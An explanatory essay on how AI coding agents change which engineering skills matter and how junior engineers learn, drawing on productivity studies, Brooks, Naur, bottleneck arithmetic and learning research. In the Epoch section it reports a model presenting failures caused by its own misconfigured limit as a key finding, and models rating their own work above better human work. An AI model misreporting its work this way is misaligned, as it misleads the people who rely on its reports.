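# Which engineering skills matter when AI writes the code, and how junior engineers learn

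## What has changed in software work, and how learning is measured

For most of the history of software engineering, engineers typed nearly all their code by hand, and beginners learned largely by doing the same. Since the early 2020s, AI tools have written a growing share of code, and at the leading AI companies they now write most of it. Many people conclude that the scarce human skill is now judgement, meaning the ability to choose between possible designs and to tell whether work is correct and good enough to use. Others ask how junior engineers, those in their first few years on the job, will develop that judgement if AI does the routine work they used to practise on.

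### From request to running system

Suppose a clinic asks for text-message reminders because patients keep missing appointments. Before anyone writes code, someone has to decide how far ahead to send the message, whether it may name the department (a text from an oncology ward could suggest to anyone who sees the phone that the patient has cancer), and how large a drop in missed appointments would justify the cost. This step is called problem framing, and it means deciding what to build, for whom, under which constraints, and what would count as success. The next step is design, where the engineer chooses where to keep the phone numbers, whether one program runs every night or each booking sets its own timer, and what should happen when the messaging service goes down.

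The engineer writes the code only after this, testing it along the way. Some of these tests are unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of the code, for instance that a cancelled appointment triggers no message. In review, a colleague reads the change before it is added to the team's shared code. Engineers also fix faults that appear after release. For example, some patients might get every reminder twice, and an engineer traces the fault to a server that restarted at midnight and ran the job again. The steps don't always happen in this order, since the team may have to return to the design after a failed test.

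Junior engineers traditionally started on the tasks with the clearest requirements. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026), in *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗*, describes the usual first jobs as changing a small feature, fixing a known problem, or following a senior colleague through the process until it became familiar. At the clinic, that might mean correcting a date that prints in the wrong format, writing the unit tests for cancellations, or implementing an opt-out reply from a written specification. A senior engineer had already framed the problem and done most of the design, and a reviewer could catch the junior's mistakes before they reached patients.

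### Completion, chat and agents

AI entered this process at the writing stage. Completion tools such as GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, suggest the next few lines as the engineer types, and the engineer accepts or ignores them. Chat tools followed with ChatGPT in late 2022. The engineer describes a problem or pastes in an error message, gets back an explanation or code, and adds any code to the project by hand. Both kinds of tool are called "coding assistants", and with both the engineer still does the editing.

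A coding agent takes an instruction such as "send each patient a reminder two days ahead, and add tests", searches the project's files, edits them, runs the program and its tests, and uses any error messages to try again. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from code completion and chat by the user's role. With an agent, the AI writes most of the code and the person mainly prompts and reviews.

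Agents have improved fast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours for software work, and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. Anthropic has released stronger models since. By September 2026, OpenAI had what it calls an automated research intern, defined in *Research acceleration* (2026) as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

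The share of code that AI writes has risen just as steeply. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents*. Google reported in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the results. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that no one has measured the share for the whole industry. The closest available figure comes from a survey by the company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42% of their code in 2025.

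However, the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much of the work it does. Anthropic sorted the decisions in sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, into planning and execution. Planning covers the goal, the general approach and how to tell when the work is finished, while execution covers details such as what code to write and which files to edit. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. So the clinic's engineer still decides what the reminder should say and when it should go out, and the agent does most of the implementation.

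The work moving to AI includes much of what juniors used to do. According to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, agents at Anthropic generate tests, check code, maintain infrastructure and move old code to new systems, and teams that rely heavily on Claude found they could increasingly leave basic coding and bug-hunting to the model. Anthropic has meanwhile cut the junior share of its technical hiring.

When code is written faster, more work also waits at later stages. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tracks 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. Coding productivity rose after firms adopted agents, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision, so only part of the gain reached the finished software. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026)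 reports that in August, agents under employees' direct guidance worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. It also finds that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) connects this to an idea that safety researchers reached in the 1980s while studying automated control systems, that automation changes the kind of work people do and creates some new work, rather than simply reducing the amount.

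The limits of agents are harder to pin down than their progress, because the length of a task seems to be a poor guide to whether an agent will find it difficult. OpenAI's agents finish some jobs of several days. Yet Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures from November in which agents completed only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a trained model. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolations from METR's tests overstate by a factor of 33 the length of task that agents finish four times in five in OpenAI's real work.

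Whether a computer can check the result may explain part of the gap. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI ability and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office and that none met its standard for employees.

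Research on learning lags well behind these tools. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) covers ten studies of programming students, all from 2023 to 2025, and all but two relied mainly on OpenAI's models of the time. Balepur and colleagues did test an agent, but they ran it on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Students using a weak chatbot have to notice and fix its mistakes, which may be good practice that they would lose with a strong agent. But a strong model can also explain code better.

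### Which skills, and how people get them

Most discussions of the subject conflate which skills are worth having now that agents write code with how people acquire those skills. Answering the first question does not settle the second. Suppose employers paid only for judgement and no longer paid anyone to write code by hand. If people can acquire judgement by reviewing an agent's work, beginners could skip most of the coding by hand. If judgement grows mainly out of years of writing code and finding out why it fails, beginners need that practice even though nobody will pay for the code. Much of the disagreement about training is over how people acquire judgement, which figures on how fast agents work cannot resolve.

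Measuring learning can help, but it is easy to measure the wrong thing. For example, two hypothetical students, Anna and Ben, finish the same programming course. Anna scores 90 on a test with AI and 50 without it, while Ben scores 70 with AI and 65 without it. Anna's assisted performance, or how well she does while AI is available, is 20 points higher than Ben's. But Ben is 15 points ahead on learning, which means what someone can do or explain later without AI. Whether the exam allows AI therefore determines which student the teacher ranks first.

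Both teachers have a reasonable view. If Anna will always have the AI at work, her score of 90 is a fair forecast of what she will produce, at least on tasks like those in the test. Her score of 50 matters when the agent makes a mistake and she has to notice it. Of the features that Maier and colleagues examined in the studies they pooled, only whether students could use AI in the exam explained a meaningful share of the differences in results.

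### How to read an experiment

Anna's and Ben's scores don't show what caused the gap between them. Anna may have learned little because she relied on AI all term, or she may have relied on it because she started out knowing less. If students choose their own tools, both explanations fit the data equally well.

The standard remedy is to assign tools to students at random, so that prior knowledge, diligence and everything else about the students differ between the groups only by luck. METR did this outside the classroom in a recent pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours of active working time to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants did not choose their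 model, so the difference cannot be explained by better engineers picking the newer one. The pilot measured performance with AI and did not test what participants had learned. Even with random assignment, people may not do what their group is supposed to do. Students in a "no AI" group can open ChatGPT in another window, and Maier and colleagues caution that many studies did not control who actually used it.

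To compare results across tests with different scoring, researchers convert them into an effect size, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose 100 students practise for a term, 50 with AI and 50 without, and then all sit a test without it. The AI group averages 60 points and the other group 66, with a standard deviation of 12 in each. The effect size is

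(60 − 66) / 12 = −0.5.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student from the AI group would score below about 69% of the students who practised without AI. By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Papers report it as *d*, or as *g* when they apply a correction that shrinks it slightly in small samples.

Another 100 students would have given a somewhat different number, and a confidence interval indicates how different. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% intervals computed from it would contain the true value. In the example, the standard error of the difference (its typical variation from one sample to the next) is 12 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2.4 points. The interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly −10.7 to −1.3 points, so the data suggest some harm, but it could be small or large. With only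 ten students in each group and the same averages, the interval would run from about −17 to +5. That range includes zero, so the result would be compatible with either serious harm or a modest benefit. People often misreport such a result as "AI made no difference".

Real intervals can be wide too. Maier and colleagues pooled their studies and estimated the effect of AI on programmers' productivity at 0.33 (interval 0.09 to 0.58) and on learning at 0.14 (interval −0.18 to 0.47). The average productivity gain is therefore fairly certain, but the effect on learning could be a moderate gain or a small loss. Cotra's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and the model could already do most of the ones it had.

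### What each kind of evidence can show

Controlled experiments, in which researchers set the task and assign the tools at random, show cause and effect most clearly. They usually last an hour or two and use a small project that the researchers made up. Results depend heavily on the setting. Maier and colleagues found a productivity effect of 0.73 in laboratory studies, but only 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and could not distinguish either of the last two from zero. Classroom trials run for weeks and end in an exam that students care about, but they are less tightly controlled. Six of the ten learning studies in the same analysis had quasi-experimental designs, which compare groups without full random assignment.

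Other researchers measure people's skills and then see who works well with AI. This can show which skills go along with good results, but not whether teaching them would improve the work, because someone who reads code well may also be more patient or more experienced. Interviews and surveys of engineers and mentors pick up changes that no test measures yet, such as what a reviewer now looks for. They are less reliable for measuring quantities, and Maier and colleagues left self-rated productivity out of their analysis because they regard it as different from measured output.

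Employment records cover far more people than any experiment and show whom firms actually hire. But interest rates and business conditions affect hiring at the same time as AI does, and payroll records don't show what anyone learned. Chen and Stratton reduce the first problem by comparing firms that had already adopted AI with firms that adopted it later and had not yet done so. This method works only if hiring in the two groups would have changed in similar ways without AI.

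## The argument that judgement matters more than writing code

People who say that judgement now matters more than coding often state only the conclusion. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. AI has made code fast and cheap to write.
2. Much of the difficulty of software lies elsewhere, in deciding what to build, designing it and checking the result.
3. When one ingredient of a product becomes cheap, the ingredients that go with it become more valuable.
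4. AI is worse at framing and judgement than at writing code, and will stay worse for long enough to matter to someone choosing what to learn.

If all four premises hold, judgement and problem framing should gain value relative to skill in writing code. The figures on how much code AI now writes are evidence for the premise that code now takes little effort to produce. The other three premises need more support.

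### Where the difficulty of software lies

The idea that code is the easier part of software is decades older than coding agents. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, used Aristotle's terms to divide the difficulty of software into essential and accidental. The essential difficulty is working out the concepts: what data the system holds, how the data relate, and which algorithms run on them. The accidental difficulty is expressing those concepts in a programming language and making them run on a real machine. "Accidental" here means that the difficulty comes with the work but isn't inherent in it.

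A patient might move an appointment after the clinic's system has sent a reminder. Deciding whether to send a second message is essential work, because someone must do it whatever the programming language. Looking up the command that sends a text is accidental work, as is finding the missing bracket that stops the program from starting.

Brooks argued that the big productivity gains of earlier decades had come from removing accidental difficulties. Most observers credited high-level languages, which spare programmers from writing machine instructions, with raising productivity at least fivefold. But Brooks argued that the remaining accidental difficulties were smaller, so removing them would raise productivity less. He thought the hardest part of building software was "deciding precisely what to build", because clients do not know what they want and have almost never thought the problem through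 in enough detail.

Brooks expected little help from AI, and that part of the essay is out of date. He agreed with the computer scientist David Parnas that generating a program automatically usually requires someone to specify the method of solution as well as the problem. Today's agents choose the method for a wide range of ordinary tasks. An agent asked for reminders two days ahead picks the data structures and the algorithm, both of which Brooks counted as essence. So his distinction between essence and accident doesn't separate people's work from AI's, and it can't show that design is safe from automation. His narrower point about requirements has held up better. He noted that even a perfect proof that a program is correct establishes only that it meets its specification, and someone still has to get the specification right.

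Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the difficulty of programming lies in the programmers' understanding. He considered the main product of programming to be a "theory" in the heads of the people who wrote the program, with the code and documents secondary. He took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows which part of the world each piece of code corresponds to, why the piece is the way it is, and how to fit in a change that nobody foresaw.

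Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the annotated code, the design documents and personal advice from the first group, but in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and documented at length. The first group spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it useless.

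If Naur is right, an engineer who accepts an agent's code without studying it has a working program but no theory of it. The engineer may not notice this until the clinic asks for a change. But Naur's evidence is thin. It consists of two cases, the compiler and a monitoring system of about 200,000 lines, and both come from Naur's own experience or from people involved.

It is also unclear whether an agent can have such a theory. Naur thought no set of rules could capture one, because it depends on recognising similarities between situations. He thought nobody could write down the criteria for those similarities, just as nobody could for the likeness of two faces or two tunes. Neural networks have since learned to recognise both from examples, without written criteria. Naur's argument is therefore much weaker against machines that learn than against machines that follow explicit rules.

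Engineers also try to write down some of their understanding for agents. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) analysed 91 files of standing instructions that engineers at a large technology company had given to a coding agent. Many of the rules cover style and naming. One requires the agent to look for existing helper functions before it implements a common task, which might have spared Naur's second group some of its patches. The study catalogues what engineers want from agents, so it can't show how much such rules improve the work.

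### If writing code took no time

Brooks also gave the argument a numerical form. Removing all the accidental work would make software ten times as fast to build only if that work took up at least nine-tenths of the effort. The same calculation works for coding. Let *p* be the share of the time that goes into writing code, and suppose AI makes that part *s* times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged. The whole job then goes

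1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. If code becomes instant, *p/s* shrinks to zero and the formula reduces to 1/(1 − p).

Suppose the reminder system takes ten hours, three of them spent writing code. With instant code it takes seven, so the job goes 10/7, or about 1.4, times as fast. However good the agent becomes at writing code, the other seven hours set the pace. The 30% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

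| Share of time spent writing code | Whole job if coding is 5 times as fast | Whole job if coding is instant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.09 times as fast | 1.11 times as fast |
| 30% | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.27 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 3.57 | 10 |

If coding is 30% of the work, making it five times faster achieves about three-quarters of the productivity gain possible from speeding up coding, whereas if coding is 90% of the work, most of that gain remains.

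In the same example, AI also changes the value of each skill. An engineer who works 40 hours a week on ten-hour jobs finishes four a week. Before AI, becoming twice as fast at everything except coding would have raised that to about 6.2, a gain of 2.2. With instant code, the engineer starts from 5.7 jobs a week, and the same improvement raises that to 11.4, a gain of 5.7. Speed at non-coding work is worth more because the engineer applies it to more jobs. Becoming twice as fast at coding would have added 0.7 jobs a week before AI, and now adds nothing.

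The change is largest in work that used to be nearly all coding. If coding took 90% of the time on each job, an engineer who doubled their speed at the rest would once have gone from 4 jobs a week to about 4.2. With instant code, the same improvement takes them from 40 jobs a week to 80.

The weak point is the assumption that everything else takes as long as before. The firms that Chen and Stratton tracked had longer reviews and more revisions after adopting agents. If the clinic's job needs an extra hour and a half of review, the gain falls from 1.43 to 1.18, and if it needs three extra hours, there is no gain.

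The gain could also be larger, because agents help with testing and tracing faults, which belong to the other seven hours. Faster coding also changes how people frame problems. Brooks thought clients could not specify a system fully until they had tried some versions of it, and recommended quick prototypes. A team that needs two weeks per prototype may build only one, but with an agent it might show the clinic three versions in an afternoon. Nobody can say which of these effects is larger without measurements from real projects.

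### What cheap code does to the price of judgement

Economists call two things complements when people use them together, so that a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Cheaper flights to an island, for example, raise demand for its hotels. Code and judgement are complements as long as useful software takes both. But whether total demand for judgement rises depends on how much more software people order once it gets cheaper.

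Suppose a firm completes 100 jobs like the reminder system each month, which together take 300 hours of coding and 700 hours of everything else. Then coding becomes instant. If clients still order 100 jobs, the firm needs only the 700 hours, so demand for judgement hasn't risen. If lower prices bring in 120 orders, the firm needs 840 hours, which is more judgement than before but less work overall. It needs more than its original 1,000 hours only if orders rise above about 143. Judgement gains relative to coding in all three cases, but engineers may still have less work in the first two.

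Pay also depends on how many people can do the remaining work. If everyone who used to write code can frame problems and review changes equally well, they will compete for those 840 hours, and pay for judgement won't necessarily rise. The argument therefore rests on an unstated assumption that good judgement is scarce.

In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some of which take more expertise than others. When automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder on average, so fewer people qualify for it and pay rises. Pay falls when automation removes the expert tasks, because more people can do what remains.

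Autor and Thompson give the example of accounting clerks and inventory clerks, whose routine tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks lost mostly the less expert part of their work, and their wages rose while their numbers shrank. Inventory clerks lost more of the expert part, and their wages fell while their numbers grew. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across US occupations over four decades.

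Applied to software, their model predicts different effects for different people. Turning a clear specification into code was one of a senior engineer's easier tasks. When AI does it, the harder tasks remain, so the model predicts that the job will pay more and be harder to enter. Junior engineers would struggle to get in, because the easier tasks were the ones they could already do. For the clinic's office manager, who knows why patients miss appointments but has never programmed, coding was the expert task. An agent that does it lets the manager build simple software without hiring anyone.

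The number of people who qualify as engineers can fall while the number making software rises. This is an inference from earlier technologies, since Autor and Thompson's data come from decades before coding agents. The prediction for senior engineers would reverse if agents became good at design, because they would then automate the expert part of the job too.

### Worthless, or worth less?

Practitioners have made the case with very different degrees of confidence. Kent Beck, who created the development method Extreme Programming, tried ChatGPT in April 2023 and concluded that 90% of his skills had lost all their value, while the leverage of the other 10% had risen a thousandfold. His post did not explain where the numbers came from or which skills belonged to the 10%, so it is best read as the complements argument with invented numbers.

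In *A proposal*, Laurie Voss, writing as Seldo (2026), argues that programming is no longer part of a software developer's job description. Voss, a co-founder of the code registry npm, calls the new job "product engineer" and thinks the skills that recent students learned are useless in the current market. The main requirement for a product engineer is product sense, the ability to find the real problem in a lot of unstructured information. This includes pushing back on what users ask for and noticing constraints they never mention.

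Voss proposes testing for judgement with an interview in which one language model plays the customer and the candidate uses another to build the software. A candidate given the clinic's request might do well by asking who else could see a patient's phone.

Voss claims that coding skill has become worthless. The bottleneck calculation supports only a weaker claim, that coding skill has lost value relative to judgement, because writing code faster adds little once an agent does the writing. For coding skill to be worthless, people would also have to use it only for writing code, but they use it to review a colleague's change, to find out why patients get a reminder twice, and to notice that a design will fail when the clinic opens a second branch.

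Oren Eini, who created the database RavenDB, defends something close to the weak claim in *Learning to code, 1990s vs 2026*. Eini wants to know whether a junior developer can debug a program when the model is wrong, and can explain why generated code is unsafe, slow, or wrong "in a way that only matters at the hundredth user". Eini writes that some developers don't know which parts of their program run on the server and which run in the visitor's browser. This confusion has caused security incidents, such as secret keys ending up in code that the program sends to every visitor.

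Voss's own list of requirements also weakens the strong claim. It includes the ability to hold a whole system in mind and spot problems in it, which comes close to having what Naur called a theory of the program. Programmers have traditionally gained that ability by building systems, and critics of the argument doubt that beginners can gain it without doing the routine work themselves.

People who hold the strong claim can point to compilers. Few engineers today read the machine instructions a compiler produces, and hardly anyone thinks less of them for it. Perhaps only specialists will eventually read code, too.

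The comparison depends on how far engineers can trust the output. A programming language's precise rules determine what the compiler's output must do, but instructions in English leave gaps. "Send each patient a reminder two days ahead" doesn't specify what to do about Monday appointments if the clinic sends no messages at weekends, and an agent that doesn't ask will have to guess. Eini draws a similar distinction between earlier tools, which took over mechanical work such as managing memory, and agents, which take over the reasoning that an engineer needs when a tool fails. The strong claim is therefore most plausible where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, as on a personal web page, and much less plausible for medical records.

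### Whether AI will take over judgement too

The argument fails if AI gets as good at framing and judgement as it is at writing code. A student who gave up programming to develop product sense would then have learned a skill that AI had also automated.

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work are relevant here because some of the tasks have no answer key. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and a single attempt without help.

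*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Epoch would still have rejected every output or sent it back for revision, so the score doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the job.

Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who can program can easily change the limit, but it is hard to suspect that a surprising result comes from one's own mistake. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but it crammed so much into a chart that the chart communicated nothing well.

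In the November round, which used newer models, Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who wants AI to do the reviewing as well.

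The trend is less reassuring for people counting on their judgement. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65% to about 82% in roughly a month. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and its staff now partly automate that step. The gaps Epoch found are a reasonable basis for planning if you are an employer hiring for next year, but not if you are a student starting a four-year degree. Epoch's scores are also only a rough guide to software engineering, because they come from a small set of tasks at a research group, and in software engineering people can correct an agent midway.

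*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. A unit test can establish that a cancelled appointment triggers no message, but not that the message should leave out the department. The clinic may learn of that mistake only when a patient complains. Training probably explains part of the gap. Developers let models attempt tasks many times and reward success, which is far easier when a computer can check the results. When Kapoor and colleagues had agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

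AI can improve at open-ended work even as the gap grows. If a model's score rises from 40 to 90 on verifiable tasks and from 20 to 40 on open-ended ones, the gap grows from 20 points to 50 while the open-ended score doubles. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

People can also make parts of an open-ended problem verifiable. For example, an agent could send two versions of the reminder to random halves of the clinic's patients, count the missed appointments, and pick the version with fewer. That count wouldn't show a breach of privacy, though, so someone would first have to think of that risk.

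Mollick (2026) is more positive in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could make for readers, gave it no further feedback, and saw both creativity and judgement in the video it produced. Mollick also finds that the model is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and that its weaknesses are harder to describe than the simple errors of older models. One user's impression of a video made to impress is weaker evidence than Epoch's graded tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that AI cannot exercise judgement at all.

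Engineers already ask agents to do some of the problem framing. The rule files that Dong and colleagues studied include instructions to infer the user's intent from context, ask when information is missing, and compare options before starting. But the engineers wanted agents to present their plans for approval, so they kept the final decision for themselves.

### Responsibility and what people want

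A common reply is that responsibility for the result and knowledge of what people want will stay with humans, however capable AI becomes.

Responsibility gives organisations a reason to keep people involved. If a reminder reveals that a patient has cancer, the clinic and its supplier have to answer for it, possibly in court, and they can't pass that responsibility to a language model. But a person can take responsibility without having much judgement. Managers already rely on engineers when they sign off on systems they don't understand, and they could come to rely on agents in the same way. One person could also sign off on the work of many agents. Responsibility creates demand for an engineer's judgement only where the person who signs off must be able to tell whether the work is right, for instance because a regulator or an insurer requires it.

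Patients know better than any model whether they would mind a text that names their department. But if Brooks is right that clients discover what they want by trying versions of a system, someone has to build those versions and find out what the clients want. Engineers often do this now, but agents could also do it by interviewing the clinic's staff and showing them prototypes. Voss's interview already depends on a language model that can play a customer well enough to test applicants.

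An agent can't take over the right to decide, which belongs to the clinic and its patients because the clinic is spending its own money and the patients are risking their own privacy. Even an agent that predicted their choice perfectly would not have made it for them. But the engineer never had that right either, so a clinic with a capable enough agent could decide without hiring an engineer. Engineers keep their place in the process only as long as they are better than agents at drawing out what clients want and foreseeing what could go wrong.

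## How beginners become skilled, and what routine work teaches them

Engineers who foresee problems well have usually spent years watching programs fail. Whether they needed those years depends on how people acquire skill, which psychologists were studying long before coding agents existed.

### What practice builds

Suppose a junior engineer writes three lines of Python that should take cancelled appointments off the clinic's list before the program sends its reminders:

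```
for appointment in appointments:
    if appointment.cancelled:
        appointments.remove(appointment)
```

The code looks correct, and it passes a test with one cancelled appointment. But if patients have cancelled both the 9:00 and the 9:30, the 9:30 patient still gets a reminder. The loop works through the list by position. It removes the 9:00 appointment from position 1, the 9:30 appointment moves up into position 1, and the loop goes on to position 2 without checking the 9:30. The usual fix is to build a new list of the appointments to keep and leave the old list unchanged while the loop runs.

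An experienced programmer may see the problem in seconds. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) explains this kind of speed in terms of memory. Working memory holds what a person is consciously thinking about, and it can handle very few new items at once. Long-term memory has no practical limit, and experts store large numbers of organised patterns there, called schemas. A schema counts as a single item in working memory, however much detail it contains. A beginner has to think about a loop, a condition and a deletion separately, while an expert recognises "deleting from a list while looping over it" and already knows what will happen. Kalyuga's review covers learners in general, so applying it to code is an inference, though a natural one.

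Practice also makes basic steps automatic. A beginner who is working out where the colon goes has little attention left to check whether the loop skips an item. Kalyuga considers fluency at specific routine tasks a prerequisite for broader expertise, and observes that high-level experts are usually fluent at the routine tasks of their field. But until recently every expert had to do the routine work, so their fluency doesn't show that this work made them experts.

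An engineer can find an unfamiliar bug with a good mental model of the machine, an accurate idea of what the computer does at each step. Programmers exercise that model by tracing, or going through code line by line and noting what each variable holds. Many beginners can't do this. Lister and colleagues tested students in several countries in 2004 and found persistent trouble with reading and tracing even short programs. In *Knowledge Markers*, Mayr (2026) cites the result as a sign that weak understanding is an old problem that matters more now that code is easy to generate. Those students had no AI, so writing code by hand evidently didn't guarantee that they understood it.

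Errors show programmers where their mental model is wrong. A junior who expects a loop to skip the 9:30 patient, and then sees that patient get a text, has learned that loops don't work the way they thought. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) attribute what developers in their experiment learned without AI to resolving errors on their own.

Routine tasks vary widely in how much of each kind of practice they provide. Correcting a date format mostly helps make the basics automatic. Writing unit tests for cancellations makes a junior engineer think of awkward cases, such as two cancellations in a row. Tracing a duplicate reminder requires a mental model of the whole system. The fortieth nearly identical test probably teaches a junior nothing, so an agent could write it instead.

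### One bug, two theories of learning

Suppose the junior reports the stray reminder to an AI, which immediately supplies corrected code. Two bodies of research suggest different answers about whether this helps the junior learn.

One view starts from the generation effect, which is that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow practice and cause more mistakes but improve later performance, such as recalling an answer instead of rereading it. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, summarise this research as showing that generating and retrieving information often leads to better long-term retention than conditions that maximise immediate performance. On this view, the junior learns from the 40 minutes spent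 tracing the loop, which the AI has removed.

Cognitive load theory starts from the limits of working memory. Someone with no schema for a problem has to search for a solution more or less at random, and Kalyuga explains that this search can take up so much working memory that the person learns slowly or not at all. The junior might spend the 40 minutes changing lines until the stray reminder disappears, and still not know why it did. A worked example sets out a solution step by step, so the learner doesn't have to search for one and can give more attention to the reasoning.

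The theory also predicts that the benefit reverses as people advance. Learners who already have the schema must reconcile the explanation with what they know, which uses up attention for no gain. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge learned more with a lot of support (d = 0.505), while knowledgeable learners learned more with little support (d = −0.428). The effect was strongest in higher education, which is some reason to expect it in programming students. Learning and the Brain also describes a meta-analysis of 43 studies on worked examples, but most of them covered school algebra and geometry, where problems tend to be much better defined than a fault in a large program.

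The two theories can be reconciled. A difficulty is only desirable if the learner has a fair chance of overcoming it, and Kalyuga recommends challenges just above the learner's current level. Teachers can also combine the approaches. In *Retrieval Practice in Stepwise Worked Examples Improves Learning* (2025), students who were prompted to recall material while studying worked examples did better on a test a week later than students who studied without prompts.

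What the theories predict for AI depends on what it supplies and on what the junior already knows:

| What the AI supplies | Junior who doesn't know how loops track position | Junior who knows but overlooked it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected code, which the junior pastes in unread | Both theories predict little learning | Both predict little learning |
| Corrected code with a step-by-step explanation | Cognitive load theory predicts more learning than from searching alone; the generation effect predicts less than from finding the answer | Both predict less learning than from finding the bug unaided |
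| A hint to try two cancellations in a row | Both predict learning if the junior can take it from there | Both predict that the junior loses little |

Corrected code serves as a worked example only if the AI explains the steps and the junior studies them. The repaired version builds a new list and contains nothing about positions, so a junior could use it for years without learning why the original failed.

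Whether someone is a beginner also depends on the task. A junior engineer with a computer science degree may understand loops well but know nothing about the clinic's messaging service. They might therefore learn from an AI's full explanation of the messaging service, but lose useful practice by asking the AI to fix a loop.

### Checking a machine's work

A junior who never becomes good at finding bugs may still have to find them in an agent's code. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed. Operators had learned the skills for both jobs by running the plant by hand. Physical skills decline without use, and people can recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often. Bainbridge also thought knowledge of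 how a plant behaves develops only through use and feedback, so operators taught it in a classroom without practice probably wouldn't understand much of it.

The first people to monitor an automated plant had usually run it manually. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. Software may be in the same position now. The senior engineers who review agents' code learned by writing code themselves, so their success as reviewers is poor evidence that people without that background will review code well.

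Shen and Tamkin say that supervising AI-written code requires reading it to verify what it does, debugging it to explain failures, and understanding the concepts well enough to tell whether the design suits the tool. They expect low-level writing, such as remembering the exact form of a command, to matter less. These requirements support the worry that people may learn to read and debug code well only by writing it, even if their jobs no longer require them to write it by hand.

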